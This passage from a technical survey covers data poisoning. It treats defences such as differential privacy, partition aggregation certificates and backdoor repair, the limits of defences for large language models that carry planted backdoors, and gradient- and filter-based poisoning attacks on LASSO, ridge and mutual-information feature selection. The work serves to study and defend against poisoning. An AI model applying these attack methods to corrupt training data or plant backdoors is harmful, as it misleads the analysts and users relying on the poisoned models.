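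$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + z\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for one of the $B$ examples in the step, $\eta$ is the step size and $z$ is the noise. With enough noise, this procedure is differentially private, which means there is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result. Researchers developed differential privacy to stop models from revealing their training data, but it also limits what a poisoner can do.

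In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^s$, where a smaller $s$ gives more protection. For $m$ examples, the limit is $e^{ms}$. Suppose $s$ is 0.1 and training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a network that misclassifies a certain image. Ten poisoned examples can raise this chance to at most 2.7%. For 50 examples the multiplier is 148, which puts the limit above 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the chance of misclassification. Training with normally distributed noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small extra probability of failure.

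The protection reduces accuracy because the noise affects every weight. If a step uses 100 examples and clips each gradient to a length of 1, the sum of the gradients is at most 100 long. In a network with a million weights, noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight has a length of about 1,000. Some of the noise averages out over many steps, and larger batches help, but the network still learns less accurately from the same data. Clipping also weakens the influence of rare but genuine examples, which often have large gradients because the network hasn't learnt them yet.

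Cinà and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Hong and colleagues that applies the same techniques to poisoning. It relies on the observation that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones. But clipping does not change a gradient's direction, and gradient matching works by choosing poison whose gradients point in a harmful direction. Many such examples could add up to a large effect even if none has an unusually large gradient. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Hong and colleagues also tried to reduce differences in gradient direction.

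Regularisation, which penalises large weights, also limits the effect of individual points, but it can make an attack more damaging. When Koh and colleagues increased it, the poisoned spam classifier's error generally rose with the L2 filter in use. They argue that a heavily regularised model is less able to fit a few poisoned points without also changing how it classifies the clean ones. Increasing regularisation did sometimes help the loss filter catch more poisoned points.

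### Partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence that can guarantee a given prediction against a certain number of poisoned examples. The defence divides the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and has the networks vote on every new input. A poisoned example belongs to only one part, so it can affect only one vote.

Levine and Feizi assigned each image to a part of the training data by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after division by the number of networks. An image's part therefore depends only on the image itself. If the defender dealt out the examples in order, inserting one at the start would shift all the others into different parts. Levine and Feizi also sorted the images within each part and fixed the random numbers used in training, so that an unchanged part would always produce exactly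 the same network.

Suppose there are 250 networks. For a particular image, 180 vote for "dog", 40 vote for "fish" and the other 30 choose other classes. The gap between dog and fish is 140 votes. A poisoned example can, at worst, change one vote from dog to fish, which narrows the gap by two. After 69 such changes, dog still leads by 111 votes to 109. After 70, each has 110. The prediction is therefore certain to survive 69 poisoned examples, or 70 if the rule for breaking ties favours dog. In general, if $n_1$ networks vote for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the guarantee covers

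$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where $t$ is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if it would lose. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version may disappear from one part while the new version appears in another. In the example, the certificate covers only 34 altered images, or 35 if ties favour dog.

The certificate makes no assumption about how the poison looks or how the attacker chose it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors. If the poison stays within the limit, the vote on an image with a trigger is the same as it would have been without the poison. This protects against the backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't have fooled the clean networks.

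Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The certified changes in the table are the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified. The total time is the number of networks multiplied by the time to train one on a single graphics processor.

| Dataset | Networks | Training images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes | Total training time |
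|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

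Using more networks raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of networks, but leaves less data to train each one. This works on MNIST because a network can learn a good deal about digits from only 50 images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on 1,000 images does worse, so the votes are more divided and the guarantees are smaller. The ordinary network in Tran and colleagues' experiments was 92.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, more than 20 points above the best vote, although it also had a different design. The defender also has to run every network for each prediction.

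Nine images are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. A certificate for nine images would cover an attack with a single poisoned image, but not the version of feature collision that used about 50. That larger attack might still fail, but the vote doesn't guarantee that it will.

Levine and Feizi obtained much larger guarantees by assuming that the attacker can change only the labels. Because the images are then trustworthy, every network can learn general features from all of them and use only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89% accurate and half of the test images were safe from 392 changed labels. This guarantee doesn't cover clean-label attacks or any other attack that changes the images.

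*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantees by using each training example in several networks instead of one. Much larger improvements may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the amount of clean data needed to learn a task limits how much poison any learner can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each network learns as efficiently as possible from its share of the data. Better ways to learn from small datasets would then improve the guarantees more than better voting schemes would.

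### Repairing a trained network

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, but it can leave a backdoor in place, as Gu and colleagues found with their street-sign network. Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, removes units that are inactive on clean inputs, since some may respond only to the trigger. It stops when accuracy on a trusted dataset has fallen by a set amount, then fine-tunes the remaining units. Chen and colleagues object that fine-pruning lowers the network's accuracy, and that trusted data may be expensive to collect.

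Neural Cleanse first tries to reconstruct the trigger. As Cinà and colleagues describe it, the defender searches for a change to the input that makes the network assign images to a particular class. If the network has a backdoor, this change is likely to be small, such as a yellow sticker. Otherwise, it is usually spread over much of the image. The defender can then add the reconstructed trigger to correctly labelled images and retrain the network on them. An attacker who expects this can make the trigger harder to reconstruct by including some correctly labelled images with the trigger in the poisoned data.

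If the defender knows which examples are poisoned, they can try to make the network unlearn them. Exact unlearning means obtaining the network that training would have produced without those examples. Retraining from scratch does this, but it takes a lot of computation for a large network. Partition aggregation makes exact unlearning faster, because removing one example requires retraining only one network. With 50 networks on CIFAR-10, this would take about a minute and a half instead of more than an hour.

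Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. One method reverses the usual training step to increase the network's loss on the poison. Another uses influence functions to estimate how the weights would change without the poison. In the earlier one-weight example, a single poisoned point lowered the slope from 1 to 1/9. At the poisoned slope, the Hessian is 9 and the poison's gradient is 40/9, so the estimated correction is 40/81. This raises the slope to only 0.60 and leaves 44% of the damage. Reversing the training step can instead overshoot, because each step raises the slope and nothing stops it at 1, so the defender has to know when to stop.

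Chen and colleagues tested a way to repair a poisoned network. They used activation clustering to find the poisoned examples, restored their original labels and continued training on them. In a digit-recognition network trained on 33% poisoned data, the error for each digit fell from 31–35% to 0–1.6% on test data that included images with the trigger. The repair took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the whole dataset for retraining from scratch.

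That result shows that a network can lose a backdoor without complete retraining. It's less informative about cases where the defender finds only some of the poison, or where the labels were already correct, so relabelling has nothing to fix.

### Defences for large language models

Most evidence on defences for large language models concerns ordinary data filtering and further training on clean data. Neither reliably prevents poisoning. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, some poisoned comments passed the filters. Further training on clean data nearly removed the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, but not the one that Hu and colleagues planted.

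Researchers have begun to adapt the older filters to other kinds of model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies spectral signatures for models that process code, and reports that backdoor attacks on these models can succeed every time with 1% of the training data poisoned. That share is several thousand times what was enough for the largest model in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues.

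The theoretical guarantee for the spectral signatures filter is hard to meet when the poisoned share is this small. If the defender scored all of that model's training documents together and 0.00016% of them were poisoned, the clean and poisoned groups would have to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. Dividing the documents into smaller groups would help, but ordinary text has no class labels to divide it by.

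Partition aggregation would also be difficult, because it would divide the training text among many small models. To guarantee an output against 250 poisoned documents, the defender would need a gap of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Dividing the 13-billion-weight model's 260 billion training tokens equally would give each model about 519 million. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million weights.

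## How poisoning changes the features chosen by LASSO, ridge and the elastic net

Poisoning's effect is much easier to follow in a linear model than in a neural network, because a linear model has one weight for each feature. With only two features, one can work out by hand which of them the model keeps before and after an attack.

### One objective and three penalties

LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all minimise half the average squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$. They differ only in $\Omega$:

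| Method | Penalty $\Omega(w)$ |
|---|---|
| LASSO | $\sum_k \lvert w_k \rvert$ |
| Ridge regression | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$ |
| Elastic net | $\rho\sum_k \lvert w_k \rvert + (1-\rho)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$ |

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of LASSO and ridge penalties in the elastic net. An analyst who wants few features might prefer a penalty that counts the nonzero weights, but finding the best fit under that penalty is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. LASSO's penalty is the closest convex substitute.

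To see why LASSO sets weights to zero, suppose that features and labels only take the values +1 and −1. Let $c$ be a feature's correlation with the label, which is the fraction of examples in which the two agree minus the fraction in which they disagree. For a model with one feature of weight $w$ and no constant term, the error part of the objective is $\tfrac{1}{2} - cw + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$.

If $c$ is positive, raising the weight from zero to a small amount $\delta$ reduces the error by about $c\delta$. LASSO's penalty grows by $\lambda\delta$, so the change lowers the total only if $c$ is greater than $\lambda$. Ridge's penalty grows by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\delta^2$, which is much smaller than $c\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, so a feature with any correlation gets some weight. The best weight is $c - \lambda$ for LASSO, or zero if that is negative, and $c/(1+\lambda)$ for ridge. The elastic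 net combines the two by subtracting $\rho\lambda$ from $c$ and then dividing by $1+(1-\rho)\lambda$. The same formulas hold for several features if they are uncorrelated.

### A two-feature example

In a hypothetical clean dataset of 100 examples, a relevant feature agrees with the label in 57 and disagrees in 43, so its correlation with the label is 0.14. An irrelevant feature agrees with the label in 53 by chance, so its correlation is 0.06. The two features agree with each other in exactly half the examples, so they are uncorrelated. With a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.1, LASSO gives the relevant feature a weight of 0.04 and the irrelevant one a weight of zero.

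An attacker now adds six examples in which the irrelevant feature agrees with the label and the relevant one opposes it. The relevant feature's correlation falls to $(14-6)/106$, or 0.075, and the irrelevant feature's rises to $(6+6)/106$, or 0.113. Only the irrelevant feature's correlation is now above 0.1, so LASSO drops the relevant feature and selects the irrelevant one. The table gives the weights for all three methods, with $\rho = 0.5$ for the elastic net. The weights after poisoning account for a slight negative correlation that the poison creates between the two features.

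| Method | Relevant feature, clean | Irrelevant feature, clean | Relevant feature, poisoned | Irrelevant feature, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| Elastic net | 0.086 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.062 |
| Ridge | 0.127 | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.107 |

Ridge and the elastic net keep both features but reverse their ranking. An analyst who kept only the top feature would choose the wrong one with any of the three methods.

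Five poisoned examples would have been enough. With four, both correlations are 0.096 and LASSO selects nothing. Deng and colleagues use the term "unstable" for features like the irrelevant one here, which a few poisoned examples can bring into the selection.

The example also helps explain why random label flips do less damage. A randomly copied example with its label flipped tends to weaken every useful feature a little and doesn't favour any particular replacement. Six such copies would on average leave correlations of about 0.124 and 0.053, and LASSO would still choose the relevant feature.

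### How the attack searches for poison

Real datasets have many correlated features with a wide range of values, so Xiao and colleagues used a gradient search. For a single poisoned point $x_c$ with a fixed label $y_c$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x_c} \; W = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(\hat{x}_j)-\hat{y}_j\big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The $m$ examples are the training data or a surrogate for it, and $f$ is the model trained on those examples and the poison together. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating Machine Learning* that an attacker who scores the attack on training data doesn't need to collect a separate validation set.

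If the attacker knows the training data, the clean model already minimises $W$, so changing the weights cannot lower it. But $W$ has no term specifically for changing which features are selected, so the selection changes as a by-product of the attacker's search for a worse model in general. In the two-feature example, the complete swap raises $W$ only from 0.4992 to 0.5006.

To follow the gradient of $W$, the attacker needs to know how the trained weights change as the poison changes. Implicit differentiation gives this for convex models, but LASSO's penalty has a corner at zero. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. At zero, any number between −1 and 1 is a subgradient, which is used in place of the slope. Because many weights are zero, the attacker would seem to have a huge number of possible directions to explore.

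The conditions for an optimal fit remove this choice. At LASSO's solution, the subgradient for feature $k$ must be

$$r_k = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_{ik}$$

where the sum covers all the training examples, including the poison. In the clean two-feature example, $r$ is 1 for the relevant feature and 0.6 for the irrelevant one. A feature can enter the selection only when its $r$ reaches 1 or −1, so this number also measures how close an unselected feature is to getting in.

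The attacker then requires the optimality conditions to keep holding as the poison moves, which gives a system of linear equations:

$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \lambda v & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial w/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\frac{1}{n}\begin{bmatrix} M \\ w^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M = x_c w^\top + \big(f(x_c)-y_c\big)\,I$$

Here $\mu$ is the average feature vector, $\Sigma$ is the average of $x x^\top$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $v$ is zero for LASSO, $I$ for ridge and $(1-\rho)I$ for the elastic net. Solving the system gives the derivatives of the weights and the constant, and applying the chain rule to these gives the gradient of $W$.

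Setting $v$ to zero is exact for the features that LASSO has selected. For an unselected feature, moving the poison slightly changes $r$ but leaves the weight at zero. The equations therefore describe LASSO's response exactly only if they are restricted to the selected features, and only until the set of selected features changes.

With several poisoned points, the search works as follows:

1. Start with a set of points and labels. The usual choice is random copies of training examples with their labels flipped.
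2. Take one point, fit the model on all the data and calculate the gradient of $W$ for that point.
3. Add the gradient to the point and move the result back to the nearest position inside the allowed box, $\mathcal{B}$. The direction of the step is $d = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}(x_c + \nabla W) - x_c$, where $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ stands for this projection.
4. Try smaller and smaller fractions $\eta$ of the step until $W$ rises by enough.
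5. Repeat for the next point, and keep cycling through the points until $W$ barely changes.

For step 4, a small positive constant $\sigma$ sets how large a rise is enough. The attacker accepts a step if

$$W(x_c + \eta d) \;\ge\; W(x_c) + \sigma\eta\,\lVert d\rVert^2$$

The 2015 paper prints this test with $\le$ and a minus sign, which is the version for minimising. Taken literally, the test would accept steps that weaken the attack. This looks like a slip, since the text describes an ascent.

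An attacker who revises earlier points has more freedom than one who adds points one at a time and never changes them. The attacker can also save time by starting each new fit from the previous solution. Keyword counts are whole numbers, so a gradient step may produce values that no real file could have. For such cases, Xiao and colleagues suggest generating candidates that each change one of the features with the largest gradients, then keeping the candidate with the highest $W$.

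Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, replicated a two-feature demonstration of the attack on LASSO. The poisoned point moved to the edge of the box of allowed values and stopped there, so the damage the attack can do depends on a limit the researchers chose. A wide box allows very harmful points that a simple outlier detector would catch, while a narrow one keeps the poisoned points among the normal data but makes them less harmful.

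### The PDF malware experiment

Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious PDF files from Contagio, a malware collection, and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. They used the 114 keywords in the 1,000 earliest files as features. They then drew five pairs of training and test sets from the remaining files, with 300 files in each training set and 5,000 in each test set, and averaged the results.

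With 20% of the training data poisoned, LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Random copies with flipped labels did much less damage to all three.

The selected features changed much sooner. LASSO's stability index, which is 1 for identical subsets and about 0 for unrelated ones, was close to 0 with less than 5% of the training data poisoned, or at most 15 files added to the original 300. The elastic net's index also fell quickly, while ridge was more stable.

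The researchers also tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who prepared the poison on a different sample of 300 files. The poison worked about as well. This attacker still had considerable advantages, because the 300 files came from the same collection as the real training data and the attacker knew the features and the algorithm.

Jagielski and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own implementation, using 141 features, 300 training files and 5,000 test files. They found that the attack was about as effective as in the original study. They measured errors in the model's predictions, so the replication supports the finding about error but doesn't test the one about features.

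### The argument that sparsity makes selection fragile

A selection is sparse if it keeps only a few features. Xiao and colleagues argue that sparse methods are easier to poison, although LASSO's penalty is reputed to make models robust. They explain this by splitting error into variance, which comes from differences between random samples, and bias, which would remain on average over many samples. LASSO reduces variance by relying on few features, but this increases bias. Random noise mostly adds variance, so LASSO is robust to it. Poisoned points all push the model in a harmful direction, so their effect is a bias and doesn't average out.

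Ridge spreads its weight over more features than LASSO, and the researchers suggest that this reduces the effect of each training point on the selection. They also cite a 2014 study by Li and Vorobeychik in which the kind of penalty LASSO uses made classifiers easier to evade.

The comparison with evasion is weaker support than it seems. If an attacker can change one feature of a malicious file by up to 1, a linear model's score can shift by as much as the size of its largest weight, so a model that concentrates its weight on a few features is vulnerable. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to 0.01, the largest possible shift is $0.01\sum_k \lvert w_k\rvert$, and LASSO keeps that sum small. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016), which shares three authors with the PDF study, concluded that the right penalty depends on the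 kind of evasion attack.

Other evidence on evasion is also mixed. Some studies found feature selection harmful, but *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) objects that two of them used filter and wrapper methods, which often produce worse models than LASSO does. A third study examined LASSO, but with an attacker that the paper considers unrealistic.

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) gives more direct support by proving that an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable. Roughly, this means that in the worst case a small change in the training data can change the result a lot. The theorem doesn't involve attackers, or show how often ordinary datasets come close to the worst case.

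It also casts doubt on the other half of the argument, that LASSO copes well with noise. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods with LASSO's penalty as often brittle under noise, which makes their selections unstable. Xiao and colleagues themselves note in a footnote that feature selection algorithms are typically unstable. LASSO's predictions may well be robust to noise even though its choice of features is not. In that case, some of the instability that Xiao and colleagues measured under attack would have occurred without the attack.

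### Small training sets

The PDF experiment had fewer than three training files per feature. In the two-feature example, a small sample helps the attacker because the irrelevant feature already correlates with the label by chance. With 100 examples, an unrelated feature's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a value of 0.06 is ordinary. Suppose the correlation in the source as a whole is 0.14 for the relevant feature and zero for the irrelevant one. If we drew another 100 clean examples, the irrelevant feature would have the higher correlation about one time in six.

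A larger sample removes most of this advantage. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is only 0.01. If the irrelevant feature's correlation is zero and the relevant one's is still 0.14, the attacker needs 1,112 poisoned examples to get the irrelevant feature selected at the same penalty. That is 10% of the training set, whereas the five examples that were enough before made up 4.8%.

The number of features matters too, because an attacker can pick whichever irrelevant feature is closest to selection. Among 100 independent irrelevant features measured on 300 examples, the largest chance correlation would typically be around 0.16, compared with less than 0.03 on 10,000 examples. Xiao and colleagues listed the ratio of training examples to features as a question for future work.

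Their limited-knowledge result counts somewhat against this explanation. Accidental correlations differ between samples, so an attack that depended on them should have worked less well when the attacker prepared it on other files. But the stability index would also fall if the poison merely disturbed a list in which many features were already nearly tied, whichever ones it promoted. The researchers averaged the index over pairs of clean and poisoned subsets. If some pairs came from different training samples, as their description suggests, ordinary sampling variation lowered the scores further.

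### Correlated features

LASSO chooses almost at random between highly correlated features, as *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) also describes, and this could explain some of the instability. Some PDF keywords are probably highly correlated, since a file that embeds a certain kind of content may need several keywords to describe it.

Suppose the relevant feature from the earlier example has a near-copy that differs from it in only one of the 100 examples and has a correlation of 0.12 with the label. LASSO selects the original with a weight of 0.04 and leaves out the copy. After an attacker adds two examples in which the copy matches the label and the original has the opposite sign, LASSO selects only the copy, with a weight of 0.037. The old and new models predict different signs for the label on only one clean example.

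This supports the part of the sparsity argument that sparse methods' feature lists are easy to change, because these methods have to choose between near-copies. It weakens another part, because the change may do little harm to predictions. The tenfold increase in error occurred at 20% poisoning, but the index had already collapsed at less than 5% poisoning.

Near-identical features are unlikely to fully explain LASSO's instability, because the elastic net should handle them better, yet its selections became unstable almost as quickly. Splitting a weight of 0.04 equally between two identical features leaves the sum of absolute weights unchanged and halves the sum of squares, so the elastic net's penalty favours keeping both.

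### Ridge as a comparison

The experimental evidence that sparsity makes feature selection more vulnerable to poisoning comes largely from ridge doing better. But ridge doesn't really select features, because the analyst decides how many of the ranked features to keep. In the two-feature example, the order of ridge's weights reverses after five poisoned examples, exactly when LASSO selects the irrelevant feature, so ridge offers no extra protection if the analyst keeps only the top feature.

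Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge was more robust partly because it selected larger subsets. But the stability index used the same number of features for every method, either the top 30 or the top 50. Subset size could still have affected the comparison if LASSO kept fewer features than this and features tied at zero weight filled the remaining places.

The gradient attack may also have been a poor test of ridge. Jagielski and colleagues compared it with a much simpler method. This method draws random points with roughly the same averages and correlations as the training data, then sets every feature to its highest or lowest allowed value. The attacker queries the model to choose the more harmful label for each point. On the PDF data, this method beat the gradient attack on ridge by 40%, measured by the poisoned model's squared error. So ridge looked more robust in 2015 partly because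 the attack on it was much weaker than the strongest available.

The same researchers used a stronger gradient attack, which also adjusted the labels, to poison models that predict a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. At 20% poisoning, the median change in the predicted dose was 151% for ridge and 139% for LASSO. For the most affected tenth of patients, the change was at least 460% for ridge and 359% for LASSO. LASSO did slightly worse than ridge among the least affected patients. These figures measure changes in predictions rather than in selected features, but they are no evidence that spreading weight over more features protects a model from poisoning in general.

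A fairer test of the sparsity argument would compare methods that keep the same number of features, use the strongest known attack on each, and repeat the comparison with larger training sets. It would also report how much the selected features vary between clean samples. The existing results are good evidence that an attacker can easily disrupt a feature list based on a few hundred examples, but weaker evidence that sparsity is the reason.

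## Other feature selection methods and the defences tried for them

The attack by Xiao and colleagues changes LASSO's selected features only as a by-product. An attacker who can edit the existing data can instead choose which features enter the selection and which leave it.

### Altering data instead of adding it

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, studied an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can change the features, the responses (the values that the model learns to predict), or both. The attacker sorts the features into a set $S$ to suppress, a set $E$ to promote and a set $U$ to leave alone, then looks for changes that minimise

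$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{k\in S} s_k w_k^2 \;-\; \sum_{k\in E} e_k w_k^2 \;+\; \sum_{k\in U} \mu_k (w_k - w_k^0)^2\Big)$$

Here $w_k^0$ is a feature's weight before the attack and $w_k$ is its weight afterwards. The positive constants $s_k$, $e_k$ and $\mu_k$ set how much each goal matters. The last term keeps the other weights steady so that the analyst is less likely to notice the attack. In the terms of Deng and colleagues, the attack does targeted feature adding and feature removal at the same time.

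The attacker's budget limits the total size of the changes, not the number of examples affected. The poisoning fraction is therefore a poor measure of this attack, which may alter every example slightly. In the two-feature example from the previous section, LASSO switched to the irrelevant feature after an attacker added five examples to 100. An attacker who can edit the data has two other ways to get the same result:

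| Attack | Examples affected | Change to each |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples | 5 new ones | Irrelevant feature matches the label, relevant one opposes it |
| Flip labels | 3 of 100 | Label changes sign |
| Shift responses, if they are numerical | 50 of 100 | Response moves by slightly more than 0.08 |

Flipping a label removes an example that supports the relevant feature and creates one that supports the irrelevant feature, so it has twice the effect of adding an example. The small shifts work because their effects all go in the same direction. They would be hard to spot, since a response of 1 becomes about 0.92 or 1.08. But both kinds of editing require access to stored data, while anyone who can submit a file may be able to add an example.

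### Getting past the corner in LASSO's penalty

LASSO keeps an unselected feature's weight at exactly zero when the data changes slightly, so an attacker who wants to promote that feature has no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues replaced the penalty with a smooth approximation. They gave each weight an upper limit $u_k$ on its absolute value, charged $\lambda u_k$ in place of $\lambda|w_k|$, and added a barrier term, $-\tfrac{1}{t}\log(u_k^2 - w_k^2)$, which grows without limit as the weight approaches $u_k$. With the best choice of $u_k$, the slope of the new penalty is

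$$\frac{\lambda w_k}{u_k}, \qquad u_k = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{t} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{t^2} + \lambda^2 w_k^2}\right)$$

This slope is continuous at zero, unlike LASSO's. With $\lambda=1$ and $t=100$, it is 0.41 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.90 at a weight of 0.1, and a larger $t$ brings it closer to LASSO's. An unselected feature now usually has a tiny nonzero weight that responds to changes in the data, so the attacker can tell which way to push it. Li and colleagues could then use implicit differentiation and the same kind of gradient search as Xiao and colleagues, constrained by the budget instead of the box.

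The same method works for two variants of LASSO. Group LASSO keeps or drops whole groups of features, because it penalises the length of each group's weight vector. Sparse group LASSO adds the ordinary LASSO penalty, so it can also drop single features within a group it keeps. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier general attack by Mei and Zhu doesn't cover these methods because it needs optimality conditions that change smoothly.

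### Results on synthetic and real data

Li and colleagues first generated 30 examples with 50 features, ten of which were relevant. By changing only the responses, they suppressed one chosen weight and promoted another while barely changing the rest. Their budget allowed a change of length 5 to the response vector, which is substantial because response vectors generated this way typically have a length of about 17. With a tighter budget, altering the features helped the attacker more than altering the responses, and altering both helped the most.

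They then attacked three practical tasks:

- **Octane ratings.** LASSO predicted the octane rating of 60 gasoline samples from measurements at 401 wavelengths. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths and promoted two whose weights had been zero. The share of variation in the test data that the model explained fell from 0.979 to 0.694.
- **Direction finding.** Group LASSO located four signal sources among 50 possible directions from the readings of 30 simulated sensors. By changing only the readings, the attack hid one source and created a false one elsewhere.
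- **Climate.** Sparse group LASSO related the temperature in Brazil to six measurements at each of 403 ocean locations. The attack replaced the most important location, just off the Brazilian coast, with another one. The explained share of variation fell from 0.55 to 0.37.

In the climate example, the false explanation may matter more than the weaker predictions, because the analyst wanted to learn which parts of the ocean are related to Brazil's temperature.

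These are demonstrations on single cases, without success rates over many targets or a comparison with random changes of the same size. Li and colleagues' claim that the attack would be hard to detect because the altered sensor readings resemble ordinary noise is also weaker than it looks. The budget allowed each reading to change by up to 1.5, 15 times the standard deviation of the noise in their simulation.

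### Steering a topic model

Mei and Zhu also poisoned latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds topics in a collection of unlabelled documents. It treats each topic as a list of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of topics. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary of the 2015 work, the attacker drives the method towards selecting topics the attacker has chosen.

The attack is another bilevel problem. The attacker changes the documents, the algorithm learns topics from them, and the attacker compares those topics with the ones they want. An analyst usually reads the most probable words in each topic to learn what the documents are about. An attacker who moved a company's name into a topic about fraud would mislead that analyst even if no classifier used the topics.

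### Filter methods

Filters rank features with a statistic, so an attacker doesn't have to predict how a trained model will respond. Many filters use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(F;Y) = H(F) + H(Y) - H(F,Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable or a pair of variables. The simplest filter keeps the features with the highest scores. Others subtract a penalty for redundancy. A popular one, mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance), picks features one at a time and reduces each candidate's score by its average mutual information with the features already selected.

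Liu and Ditzler presented what they described as the first poisoning attack on information-theoretic filters in *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR* (2019), and a more general version in *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (2021). Most of these filters start with the feature that has the most mutual information with the label, then judge later candidates partly by what each adds to that first feature. The attacker therefore tries to get a chosen feature, the "fake best", selected first, which can change all the later choices.

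The attacker considers only the label and two features, the true best and the fake best, and works out how many examples of each combination of their values to add, starting with one added example and increasing the number until the fake best scores higher. Every added example must contain a pairing of a feature value and a label that already occurs in the data. The attacker copies the remaining features from randomly chosen real examples.

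Liu and Ditzler tested this on 16 datasets with seven filters, each of which kept 15% of the features. They tried nearly every possible fake best feature, or the 500 strongest candidates in large datasets. With the most damaging choice, the stability index fell to about 0.2 on five of the datasets. Classification error usually rose as well, though it fell in a few cases. On a wine dataset, the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier used after one of the filters rose from 9.2% to 23.3%.

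This attack used much more poison than the one on LASSO. The wine result required adding 58 examples to the original 134, which made 30% of the data poison. In the classification tests, the fraction ranged from about 7% to 46% across the datasets. In the PDF experiment on LASSO, less than 5% brought the stability index close to zero. This difference doesn't prove that filters are more robust, because the attacker had a harder goal here, which was to replace the strongest feature with a particular weaker one.

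The wider the gap between the two features, the more examples the attacker must add. Suppose features and labels are balanced and take only two values, so that mutual information ranks features by the size of their correlation with the label. In the two-feature example, the correlations are close, and five added examples reverse their order. If the correlations were 0.6 and 0.1 in 100 examples, the attacker would need to add 26. Liu and Ditzler likewise found that making a weaker feature look best required more poison, and that an attack without the restriction on feature values and labels needed fewer added examples.

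Liu and Ditzler argue that the poison would be hard to detect because its values look normal, but they didn't test it against a detector. An analyst might notice that a dataset had grown by almost half. The attack also depends on the filter building up a subset from the best feature. They note that a filter that starts with all the features and removes them one by one would require a different attack.

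Gupta, Golota and Ditzler (2021), in *Attack Transferability Against Information-Theoretic Feature Selection*, found that gradient-based poisoning could greatly reduce the stability of three filters on five datasets.

### Methods without a published attack

No published poisoning attack seems to target wrapper methods or filters that rank features by correlation, although the calculation above suggests that an attack on such filters would be easy to build. Xiao and colleagues include wrappers in their attacker model but don't test them. Any poison that misleads the classifier inside a wrapper could also change which features the wrapper selects, but nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect.

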